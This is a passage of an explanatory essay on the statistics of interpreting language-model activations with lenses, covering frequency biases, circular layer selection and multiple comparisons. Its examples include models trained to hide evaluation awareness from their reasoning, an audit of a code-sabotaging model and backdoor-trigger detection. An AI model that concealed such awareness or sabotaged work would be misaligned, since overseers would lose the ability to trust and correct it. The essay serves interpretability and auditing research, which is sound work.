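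Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why more than one explanation can fit. Underspecification means that the evidence is consistent with many explanations, and the main remedy is to allow fewer of them. Overdetermination means that the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour on its own, and the main remedy is to run more discriminating tests, usually interventions. Limiting a list to k words helps with underspecification, but they warn that requiring simplicity does not always leave a single explanation. In work on circuits (the parts of a network that researchers credit with a behaviour), many incompatible candidates remain even when each must be both accurate and as small as possible.

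One objection is that the model computes its answer in one particular way, so only one description can be true. Méloux and colleagues reply that a researcher who believes this still needs evidence to identify that description. The model in the example may well have stored "France" and "capital" separately, but the vector would also be (5, 6) if it had stored "Paris" and a little extra "France".

The fact that many lists fit one activation is a problem for content claims that treat one list as the activation's contents. For these claims, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. Readout claims are unaffected, because a fixed lens gives a fixed ranking.

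### Changing the lens, k and the fitting text

With 100,000 words, nobody can write out every list that fits the activation. Researchers can instead repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and report which conclusions still hold.

The choice of lens can matter a great deal. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes a method that uses a lens's top words as clues to longer phrases. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, when only the lens was changed, the method ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens and logit lens directions for the same word become fairly similar between about 38% and 58% of the way up the layers, where their average cosine reaches about 0.7. But the two lenses rarely agree on the top word in those layers.

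To test the choice of k, a researcher can repeat the decomposition with 10, 16 and 25 words and note which words appear or disappear. To test the effect of the fitting text, it makes sense to fit one lens on each half of the sample and another on a different kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues tried several changes to the method, such as using medians instead of means and holding attention patterns fixed, and scores on their tests stayed fairly consistent. This suggests that average performance doesn't depend much on those choices, but a claim about one word in one cell needs its own check.

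In the two-dimensional example, "Paris" comes first in the ranking and in the decompositions that gradient pursuit finds, so a researcher can safely report that the activation points towards "Paris". The decompositions don't support the claim that the model is holding "France" as a separate item, because "France" is missing at k = 1 and its weight at k = 2 is 0.5 in one exact decomposition and 5 in the other.

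Some disagreements are expected. The logit lens works badly in early layers, so its failure to show a word there is only weak evidence against a J-lens reading. Researchers should decide which changes ought to leave the result intact before they look at it, or they can explain away any disagreement. Agreement can also mislead, because all three lenses use the same output matrix and can share its errors.

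## Words that rank high whatever the prompt says

All three lenses can wrongly favor certain words, whatever the prompt says. Nobody mistakes a comma for a finding when it tops the list in half the cells of a prompt, but a weaker bias is harder to spot. For example, "people" might reach the top 25 on one prompt in five, and a researcher who reads only one prompt can't know this.

The advantage can come from two places. Let d be a word's direction at some layer and m the average activation there over many unrelated prompts. Apart from the final rescaling, which affects every word alike, the word's score on an activation h is

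d · h = d · m + d · (h − m)

The term d · m is the same on every prompt, so a word whose direction d lines up with the average activation m has a higher baseline score. The other term changes with the prompt and tends to vary more when d is longer.

### Common words

Some models add a third term. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) adds a learned vector b at the end of its final normalisation. This gives every word a fixed bonus, equal to the inner product of b with the word's row in the output matrix. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between these bonuses and how often words occur in text, for GPT-2 small. Removing b from that model raised the divergence between its average predictions and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, the divergence rose only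 to 0.17. Many newer models use the normalisation formula given earlier, which has no b, but d · m can still favour common words.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the total bias of a lens by averaging the probability it gives each word over a large sample of text and comparing these averages with those of the model's final output. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model diverge by only 0.0068 bits.

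The tuned lens had far less bias, but this only means that its average predictions match the model's, which often include "the". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied it to Pythia-6.9B. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. They argue that the model itself guesses common words until it has gathered enough context, and they ran extra tests on the lens to support this. However, the tuned lens's constant could produce a similar pattern, because common words are the safest prediction when a vector contains little information. Either way, "the" in an early cell is not evidence about the prompt.

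### Long directions

A small difference in the lengths of two words' directions can greatly change how often each word ranks near the top of a list. Suppose both words' scores on unrelated prompts follow bell curves centered on zero, but one word's direction is 20% longer, so its scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. If a score of 4 is enough for the top ten, the word with the longer direction reaches the top ten 43 times in 100,000, compared with 3 times for the other word.

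Nanda raises this problem with the evidence that Claude represents ideas in English by default, even when it works in another language. English tokens are more common, so their vectors may be longer. Their scores would then vary more, and they would appear more often in top-k lists. Nanda offers this as a possibility without reporting the lengths, and still thinks the results favour English on balance. Anyone with the model's weights and a fitted lens could compute the vector lengths without running any prompts.

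Cosine similarity is one remedy, because it divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use it to score a single word. It does not equalise words completely, because a word's scores still vary more when its direction aligns with those along which activations vary most.

### A few very large dimensions

In many models, a few dimensions of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) removed three of the 768 dimensions from GPT-2's last layer and recalculated the cosine similarities between pairs of vectors. The new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. A lens score is also an inner product, so a word whose direction has a large entry in one of these dimensions can have its score raised or lowered substantially on every prompt.

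In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Llama-3 8B normally predicted 8,034 different tokens as the next word. When they kept only 12 outlier dimensions of its last layer and set the rest to zero, it predicted 150, mostly "in", "and" and punctuation. Keeping 12 random dimensions instead left about 2,400, and removing only the outliers raised the count to 12,030. Four other models behaved similarly, but OPT, Gemma and StableLM differed in various ways, so researchers need to check this for each model they study.

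These dimensions are large on most inputs. Massive activations, a separate phenomenon, occur only at particular positions or tokens, where a value can be 1,000 times the average. They are one reason to exclude the opening positions of each text when fitting a J-lens.

### The replication on GPT-2

The failed replication on LessWrong ran into several of these effects. Its author fitted J-lenses to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next word on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and the two practically tied at the remaining layer. In the small model, the median rank of the model's next word was between 1 and 43 at every layer with the logit lens. With the J-lens, it was in the thousands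 in early layers and between 5 and 38 in the last two.

A coding error is an unlikely explanation. The author's program reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was set to the identity, and its gradients matched a direct numerical check.

The author then tested whether word frequency could explain the gap. The bonus from b had a correlation of 0.656 with log frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Subtracting the bonus moved the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Much of the apparent early success at predicting the next word therefore came from favoring common words, which are often the next word. But the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so the bonus doesn't explain the gap.

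When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens beat the logit lens on a prediction test at 7 of 11 layers, even though it gave nearly the same answer to every prompt. Only nine different words ranked first across all 60 prompts, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Counting the distinct top words across prompts is a quick way to catch this problem, and the count would be worth reporting alongside any score based on ranks.

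The replication is weak evidence about the J-lens on current models. GPT-2 is small and old, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The author also fitted the J-lens on little text, though adding more barely changed the results. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text had more effect. It improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse everywhere.

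The most important limitation is probably the measure, which tests only the next word, although the J-lens also covers later ones. Nanda points out that even in Anthropic's own tests, versions of the J-lens that ignore effects on later positions do only slightly better than the logit lens.

A second test in the replication is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of the small model, the author compared how well the lenses predicted words up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what the J-lens is for. The J-lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, meaning its probabilities were at least 3,000 times lower. However, the words that follow in a text are mostly common ones, and neither test measures whether a lens can find an unspoken step like "France". The replication refutes the claim that the J-lens is better on every model and task, but not the narrower claim about intermediate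 steps, which Nanda's replication on a much larger Qwen model supports.

### Dog against cat

Words that score high regardless of the input can also distort a comparison between two words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. Each patch, a small square of the picture, takes up one token position, so a lens can score words for each patch. In pictures of dogs on grass, the logit lens scored "grass" above "dog" on the dog's patches in early layers, while the J-lens scored "dog" higher from layer 12. The J-lens may have detected the dog earlier, or the two lenses may score different words higher whatever the picture shows.

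To find out, Lee and colleagues took six pictures of dogs and six of cats, with the animals' outlines marked, and compared "dog" with "cat". Under the logit lens, "dog" beat "cat" on the cats' own patches until about layer 45 of 78, although these pictures contained no dogs. Anyone who looked only at the dog pictures would have credited the lens with recognising dogs. The researchers therefore used a margin:

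margin = share of dog patches where "dog" wins − share of cat patches where "dog" wins

A lens that always ranks "dog" higher gets a margin of 100% − 100% = 0. The logit lens's margin was small and unstable before about layer 50, falling to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43. The J-lens distinguished the animals starting at the first layer.

Because the margin counts only wins, a strong bias can hide real information. Suppose "dog" outscores "cat" by 5 on dog patches and by 3 on cat patches. "Dog" wins everywhere and the margin is zero, but subtracting 4 from both differences would separate the animals perfectly. The logit lens's output in the middle layers may therefore have contained more information than its margin suggests.

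The test also used only twelve pictures and one pair of words. Lee and colleagues averaged their J-lens directions over 23 images instead of ordinary text. In smaller Qwen models with the same kind of image encoder, the J-lens separated dogs from cats only weakly, and the logit lens did better in late layers.

### Corrections and their costs

For a full ranked list, researchers can correct each word's score using that word's scores on unrelated prompts. Subtracting the average of those scores removes d · m and any bonus from b. Dividing the result by their standard deviation also corrects for long directions. The table shows both corrections with invented numbers for the champagne prompt.

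| Word | Score | Average on unrelated prompts | Standard deviation | Score minus average | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| people | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
| France | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |

"The" has the highest raw score, "people" leads after subtraction, and "France" leads only after standardisation.

Gurnee and colleagues subtract an average when they build concept vectors, but their standard word lists use uncorrected scores. Some of their experiments include a baseline that also helps account for words that rank high whatever the prompt. In one, Claude was told to think about a concept, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept's word almost never topped a list without that instruction, so a general tendency to rank high cannot explain why the word appeared when the instruction was given.

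Subtraction also removes anything the model does represent on every prompt. If a model that sabotages code represents "secretly" whenever it writes code, subtracting an average over its own coding sessions will cancel that signal. Taking the average from an unmodified model, like the one in Anthropic's comparison, avoids this. Subtracting an average over unrelated prompts would not remove words that the lens copies from the current prompt. Belrose and colleagues found that, in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top word was often the input token.

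Standardisation requires a good estimate of each word's spread. With 100 prompts and bell-shaped scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, and by more if the word scores very high on a few prompts and near its average on the rest. The score for "champagne" may hardly vary across 100 prompts unrelated to wine, and then a passing mention of a party could put it many standard deviations above normal. Among 100,000 words, those with underestimated spreads will tend to rank highest. Setting a minimum standard deviation helps, though the choice of minimum can also affect the result.

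The set of scores a researcher standardises over also matters. In a method for finding backdoor triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues standardise each layer's scores across the vocabulary. This makes layers comparable but leaves the order of words within each layer unchanged, so it can't remove a bias towards particular words. They had that problem when they used the J-lens to read weight changes in Qwen3.5-4B. The J-lens improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but rarely improved its rank after they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

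When a study concerns only a few words, control words are simpler. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, counts how often a word reaches the top 100 and subtracts the rate for a control word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scores a group of words about being tested, both with and without subtracting the score of a control group. A good control has about the same frequency as the word of interest, a direction of about the same length at that layer, and no connection to the topic. "Italy" may match "France" well on frequency, but a prompt about champagne could raise the scores of both words, and subtracting one from the other would then remove part of the real effect.

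## Choosing layers and examples after seeing the results

A researcher can correct every word's score for the lens's biases and still mislead readers by trying many layers and reporting the one where the effect looks strongest. Statisticians use "selection" to mean picking out part of the data for closer analysis. Some selection is unavoidable, because nobody can report every cell of every prompt. It does harm when the researcher uses the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this circular analysis, or double dipping.

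The layer that scores best usually does so partly because of a real effect and partly by luck, and a circular analysis counts the luck as part of the effect. The luck comes from which prompts were sampled, since a model produces essentially the same activations every time it reads a given prompt. Researchers want to know how well a lens works on prompts in general, but they test it on a sample, and a layer that does especially well on one set of 200 prompts may do worse on the next 200.

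### High correlations in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) scanners record a signal related to blood oxygen in 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between this signal and people's scores on personality or emotion scales. One study reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety. These correlations were too high, because two noisy measures can't be expected to correlate that well even if the things they measure are perfectly correlated. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability means how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. Using optimistic reliabilities of 0.8 for the scales and 0.7 for the scanner,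 Vul and colleagues calculated an expected maximum of 0.74.

Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles that reported a total of 274 significant correlations. The methods sections rarely explained how the researchers had calculated the correlations, so Vul and colleagues emailed them a short survey and got details for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had calculated a separate correlation for every voxel, selected the voxels with the strongest correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

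This procedure finds strong correlations in pure noise. Vul and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, but this would not help an investor predict their prices the following week.

Circular selection can also create a difference between two groups. In one study of jealousy, activity in a brain region called the insula had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women. But the researchers had picked the spot because the correlation was high there in men, so chance inflated only the men's figure. The same bias would arise if an auditor found the cell where "secretly" ranks highest in a model trained to sabotage code, and then checked the word's rank in the same cell of an unmodified model.

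The researchers under criticism objected that their method was different. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid single-step method. The researcher tests every voxel, correcting for the number of tests, and then reports correlations only to describe the voxels that passed. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary*, also thought the criticism was overstated and unfair to sound statistical methods.

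In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but denied that it shows how strong the correlation is. They quoted papers that had treated the inflated numbers as real strengths, including one that compared the 74% of variance "explained" by a brain region with 16% for a questionnaire. I think Vul and colleagues had the stronger argument, and their distinction also applies to lenses. A corrected search over layers may establish that some layer contains information about a concept, but the best layer's score will still exaggerate how well the lens reads it.

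A strict search doesn't protect the follow-up analysis either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then compared A with B in the voxels it identified. This comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, rather than the expected five or so, because the search tended to select voxels where the response to A was high by chance.

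How much the published correlations were inflated is mostly unknown. When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of one reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56 on independent data. The relationship is still substantial, but it explains 31% of the variance instead of 66%. As Yarkoni pointed out at the time, small samples increased the inflation. The studies with correlations of 0.8 had 12 participants on average.

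The practice was common well beyond social neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since some distortions are small and some don't affect the central result. Five researchers from different sides of the dispute, including Vul and Nichols, later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but disagreed on whether papers should ever print them. Borck (2014), in *How to Do Voodoo with Functional Neuroimaging*, judged that laboratory practice had hardly changed.

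### The best of 25 layers

The inflation is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a lens's score for "France" separates prompts that imply France from prompts that don't. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random prompt that implies France scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose also that the score contains no information at any of 25 layers, and that each layer's AUC has a standard error of 0.04, which is what about 100 prompts of each kind would give. Any one layer, chosen in advance, has an expected AUC of 0.5. But the largest of 25 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer has an expected AUC of

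0.5 + 1.97 × 0.04 ≈ 0.58

This is about two standard errors above chance, which would normally pass for a significant result.

In a real model, errors at different layers are correlated because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream. A prompt that scores high by luck at layer 20 will probably also score high at layer 21. If the errors of every pair of layers have the same correlation ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent layers.

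| Layers examined | Expected AUC of the best layer |
|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 0.50 |
| 25, independent | 0.58 |
| 25, correlation 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 25, correlation 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 25, identical | 0.50 |

In a real model, nearby layers are more alike than distant ones, so the inflation will fall somewhere between the extremes. Correlation reduces the inflation, but it also means that chance can raise a whole band of layers to 0.57 together. Ten neighbouring layers that agree may therefore amount to little more evidence than one.

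Inflation from selecting the best result depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of options. With no signal and 100 prompts of each kind, increasing the number of independent options from 25 to 1,000 raises the expected best AUC only from 0.58 to 0.63. With 17 prompts of each kind, the standard error is 0.1, and the expected best AUC from 25 layers is 0.70 even without a signal. Inflation is smaller when one layer is much better than the rest, because that layer would score highest on almost any sample.

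### Everything else a researcher can choose

Besides the layers, a researcher in a lens study can choose the prompt, the token position, the watch list (the set of words whose appearance counts as a hit), the cut-off k and the text for fitting the lens. With 20 prompts, ten positions, three bands of layers, five watch lists, three values of k and two fits, there are 18,000 combinations. Many would give nearly the same result, so they amount to far fewer than 18,000 independent tries, but nobody can say how many fewer without checking.

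The watch list is especially easy to adjust without noticing. A researcher might see "fraud" in the readings of a misbehaving model, add it to a list of suspicious words, and then report that the model scores high on the list. The researcher may not intend to deceive anyone. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, an audit of one branch of brain research, describes how researchers alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

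Researchers have good reason to want some flexibility in choosing layers. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar choice by researchers who record electrical or magnetic signals from the brain and pick the time window for analysis after seeing the data. This lets them adapt to differences between experiments and catch effects that a window taken from earlier work would miss. Layers pose the same problem because the same word can first appear at different layers with different lenses, so a researcher who used the layer from another study could easily look in the wrong place. The choice of layer can therefore depend on data, as long as the final measurement uses different data.

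Researchers usually choose a figure's example last, after seeing their results, even though readers see it first. A grid with "France" in its middle layers establishes that the word ranked high on that prompt. It gives no error rate, because it doesn't show how many prompts the researcher tried or how many of them gave a misleading word. If a lens produces a wrong but convincing intermediate word on 5% of prompts, a researcher who tries 50 prompts can expect two or three misleading grids that look as good as correct ones.

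In the 2010 exchange, Kriegeskorte compared plots of selected data with drawings. A plot of all the data is evidence, and a hand-drawn sketch can fairly explain a hypothesis. A plot of selected data mixes the two, but readers take it for evidence. Researchers who want to show a striking grid can label it an illustration, state how many prompts they tried, and print a few randomly chosen grids beside it.

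### Holding data back

The usual remedy is to make every choice on one part of the data and measure the result on held-out data. The researcher with 25 layers could pick the best one on half the prompts and report its AUC on the other half. If there is no signal, the expected AUC is again 0.5. The standard error is larger, because only half the prompts count towards the final figure.

The claim determines what must differ between the two halves. The five researchers in the 2010 exchange agreed that a claim about people in general requires different people in each half, while a claim about the people in the study requires only separate scanning runs. In a lens study, new wordings of the champagne prompt can support a claim about champagne and France, but a claim about intermediate steps in general requires prompts about other countries, and preferably new kinds of question.

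Suppose a researcher makes 200 prompts by putting each of 40 countries into five templates. A random split will put most countries and every template in both halves, so a layer that happens to suit one template would do well in both. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the layer on 20 countries in three templates (60 prompts) and test it on the other 20 countries in the other two templates (40 prompts). The remaining 100 prompts have to be left out of the test because each shares a country or a template with the first group. This wastes half the prompts, but prompts are far less expensive than time in a brain scanner.

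A split can give less protection against false findings when closely related words fall in different halves. "France" and "French" share much of the same direction in the residual stream, so a chance result that favours one will tend to favour the other. It is safer to put "France", "French" and "Paris" in the same half. The same applies to a watch list, where "tests" and "testing" add little confirmation for a layer chosen with "test".

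Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The researcher splits the prompts into, say, five groups, makes all choices on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The selection has to be nested, which means redoing it from scratch in every round. To show the effect of not doing this, Kriegeskorte and colleagues picked voxels using all their data before separating training runs from test runs. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of picture a person saw and the task the person was doing more than 90% of the time, but it did about as well on random numbers. When they picked voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the task result disappeared too, but the picture result held up, with accuracy falling to about 75%.

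With nested selection, each round may pick a different layer. The final score therefore measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and using it, not the performance of layer 21 or any other single layer.

Sometimes a researcher can use all the data for both selection and testing by selecting on something unrelated to the result. For example, they could choose the layer where "France" scores highest on average over both kinds of prompt, then test whether its score differs between the two kinds. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that this can fail when the groups differ in size. The smaller group's average is noisier, so the chosen layer is more likely to be one where that group scored high by luck, which biases the difference.

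Held-out data also becomes a weaker check when it is reused. A researcher who dislikes the result, changes the watch list and tests again on the same prompts has begun to choose the list based on those prompts. Safety audits are harder still, because an auditor may have only one transcript of the incident and no data to hold out. The auditor can still use other transcripts to choose the layers and words before opening that one.

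### Can a lens tell that a model suspects a test?

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows both good practice and its limits. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. They could then use the sign as a label for each prompt and check a lens against it. The sign mostly follows exam-like features of the question. With a system prompt reminding the model of this habit, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench.

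The researchers fitted the J-lens on the original model, so that the lens contained no information about the meaning of the sign, and then applied it to the trained model. They averaged its scores over layers 24 to 58. They based this range on the 38–92% of model depth that Gurnee and colleagues had reported for a different model, so the new labels did not influence it.

They still chose the scoring method and position after seeing the results. They tried 22 ways of scoring words at 11 positions, 242 combinations in all, and highlighted the one with the highest median AUC across four benchmarks. That combination used an extended list of words about testing, minus a list of words about ordinary use, at the position just before the model starts to reason. The table compares it with the original list from Gurnee and colleagues, which has only "fictional" and "simulation", at the same position.

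| Benchmark | Original list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added signs of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Luck in the sample of prompts can't explain a median of 0.717, because the best of 242 independent combinations with no signal would reach only about 0.53, judging by the published confidence intervals. The comparison is slightly unfair to the original list because it uses the position where the extended list did best. At the end of the user's message, the original list has a median of 0.562, still far below 0.717.

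A more serious possibility is that the winning list responds to some other feature of the prompts that happens to correlate with the sign. The results for linear probes (trained directions in the activations) give a reason to worry. The researchers properly used held-out data, choosing each probe's layer on separate benchmarks, and the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 at the same position. But when they chose layers for 12 neutral directions in the same way, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores was higher, at 0.692. They ran no such comparison for the lens.

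BBH has a feature of this kind. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the extended list scores 0.975, while the original list scores 0.022, an almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The model has read only one word of the question at that point, so neither list can be detecting a suspicion of being tested. A random split of BBH would not reveal the problem, because both opening words would appear in both halves. The researchers point out the problem and advise against drawing wider conclusions from scores at such positions.

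Their results on three other benchmarks come close to a held-out test, because those benchmarks weren't used to choose the list or the position. The benchmarks were run under different system prompts and had enough answers both with and without the sign to calculate an AUC. The extended list scored 0.530 and 0.492 in two runs of MMLU, 0.566 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 0.588 on IFEval (tests of following instructions). These scores are much closer to chance than 0.717. The comparison is imperfect because nearly all MMLU and TruthfulQA prompts produced the sign, leaving few prompts without it and perhaps little real variation to detect.

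The researchers conclude that none of their methods reliably detects when the model recognizes a test. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results makes this conclusion safer, because it can only have made the lens look better, and even the best of 242 combinations did no better than chance on Triggers. Recommending the extended list for audits is harder to justify. Anyone who wants to do so would need to commit to the list and the position now, then test them on new benchmarks and another model.

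## Searching thousands of readings at once

A researcher who fixes the watch list, layers and cut-off before seeing any results can still report a false finding by checking every cell of a long prompt. Among thousands of cells, at least one will usually pass the cut-off by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and brain imaging researchers know it from a study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon when it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

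### A dead salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Each photograph stayed up for 10 seconds, followed by 12 seconds of rest. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

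A threshold of 0.001 lets through one voxel in a thousand by chance, so noise alone should produce about eight. Getting 16 is less surprising because standard processing blurs the images, so a chance fluctuation raises several neighbouring voxels together. This also helps explain why the rule about groups of three gave so little protection. When the researchers corrected for the number of voxels, using two different methods, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

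In the full paper of the same name, Bennett, Baird and colleagues also checked fMRI articles from five journals, all published in 2008. Depending on the journal, between 60% and 75% corrected for multiple comparisons. Many of the others used the same strict-looking cut-off, such as 0.001, whether the search covered 15,000 voxels or 45,000. The top-10 rule for lens readings has the same weakness, because researchers apply it unchanged to a ten-word question and to a transcript of many thousands of tokens.

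### Fifteen hits from nothing

Suppose a lens has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, and a researcher reads 25 layers at 200 positions, which makes 5,000 cells. The watch list has 30 suspicious words, and a hit is any appearance of one of them in a cell's top ten. The simplest null hypothesis is that the list has nothing to do with the prompt, so that each word is equally likely to take any rank. Then:

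expected hits per cell = 30 × 10 / 100,000 = 0.003

expected hits per prompt = 5,000 × 0.003 = 15

The researcher should expect 15 chance hits on the 200-token prompt even if the list has nothing to do with it, and 1,500 on a transcript of 20,000 tokens. A figure showing one of these hits looks persuasive because the chance of a hit in any particular cell is only about one in 333. Scanning the grid without a list produces more chance hits, because the list is then effectively every word the researcher would have found suspicious. If there are 300 such words, the expected number of chance hits on the 200-token prompt is 150.

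Short lists and short prompts carry much less risk. The cell counts of Yan and colleagues involve a single intermediate word, a 30-token prompt, 35 layers and a vocabulary of 150,000. The same calculation gives 0.07 expected chance hits for them, too few to distort a comparison of lenses.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept any "fact" placed in a special tag in its prompt, then tested whether it still represented false ones as false. They searched the J-lens top ten for 50 words such as "false" and "mistaken", at every fitted layer and every token of the answer. A few hits among thousands of readings would have meant little, so they averaged over tokens and compared the averages between conditions. In the original model, a false fact raised the average well above its level with no fact in the prompt. In the trained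 model, false facts gave about the same average as true ones. Averaging left only one comparison per layer, though it could also hide a real sign of doubt at only one or two tokens.

### Why real ranks are not uniform

The figure of 15 measures the size of the search, but the number of chance hits on a real prompt could be far higher or lower because real ranks are not uniform. Many vocabulary entries are fragments, symbols or pieces of computer code that seldom reach the top of a list in the middle layers. If only 20,000 of the 100,000 entries ever reach the top ten, and all 30 watch-list words are among them, the expected number of hits rises from 15 to 75. Biases towards particular words, which Petrowitsch and colleagues note for the logit lens, also change the total.

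Hits also come in groups. For their blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues compiled 28 tokens that indicate awareness of a staged scenario, including "fake", "fak", "faker" and "sham", so one idea could produce several hits in one cell. A word that ranks high at one layer also tends to rank high at the next. Grouping doesn't change the expected total, but it makes large totals much more common. If hits always came in groups of five, with an average of three groups (15 hits) per prompt, a prompt would have 25 or more hits about 18% of the time, compared with 1% if hits were independent.

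For both reasons, a researcher needs ranks from real comparison prompts or models to say how surprising a total is. But the uniform calculation takes only a minute and is enough to show when a handful of hits is no more than chance would produce.

### Bonferroni correction

Corrections for multiple comparisons control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. If an auditor reports 40 readings with a family-wise error rate of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that all 40 are real effects. With a false discovery rate of 5%, about two of the 40 may be false. When no effect is real, as with the salmon, every finding is false and the two rates are equal.

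The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below a chosen level α. The researcher counts the tests, m, and rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. This works because the family-wise error rate can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' false-positive probabilities, which is at most m × α/m = α.

For 5,000 cells and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00001. If a word from the 30-word list ranks first in some cell, its p-value under the uniform null is 30/100,000, or 0.0003, because any of the 30 could have ranked first. This is the smallest p-value a single reading from the list can have, and it is 30 times the threshold, so no such reading can pass. One word named in advance just reaches the threshold when it ranks first, with a p-value of 1/100,000, but fails at rank 2.

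Narrowing the search makes the threshold less strict. If the researcher names one position in advance, such as the last token of the prompt, only 25 cells remain and the threshold rises to 0.002. Any word on the list then passes at rank 6 or better.

### Shuffling the labels

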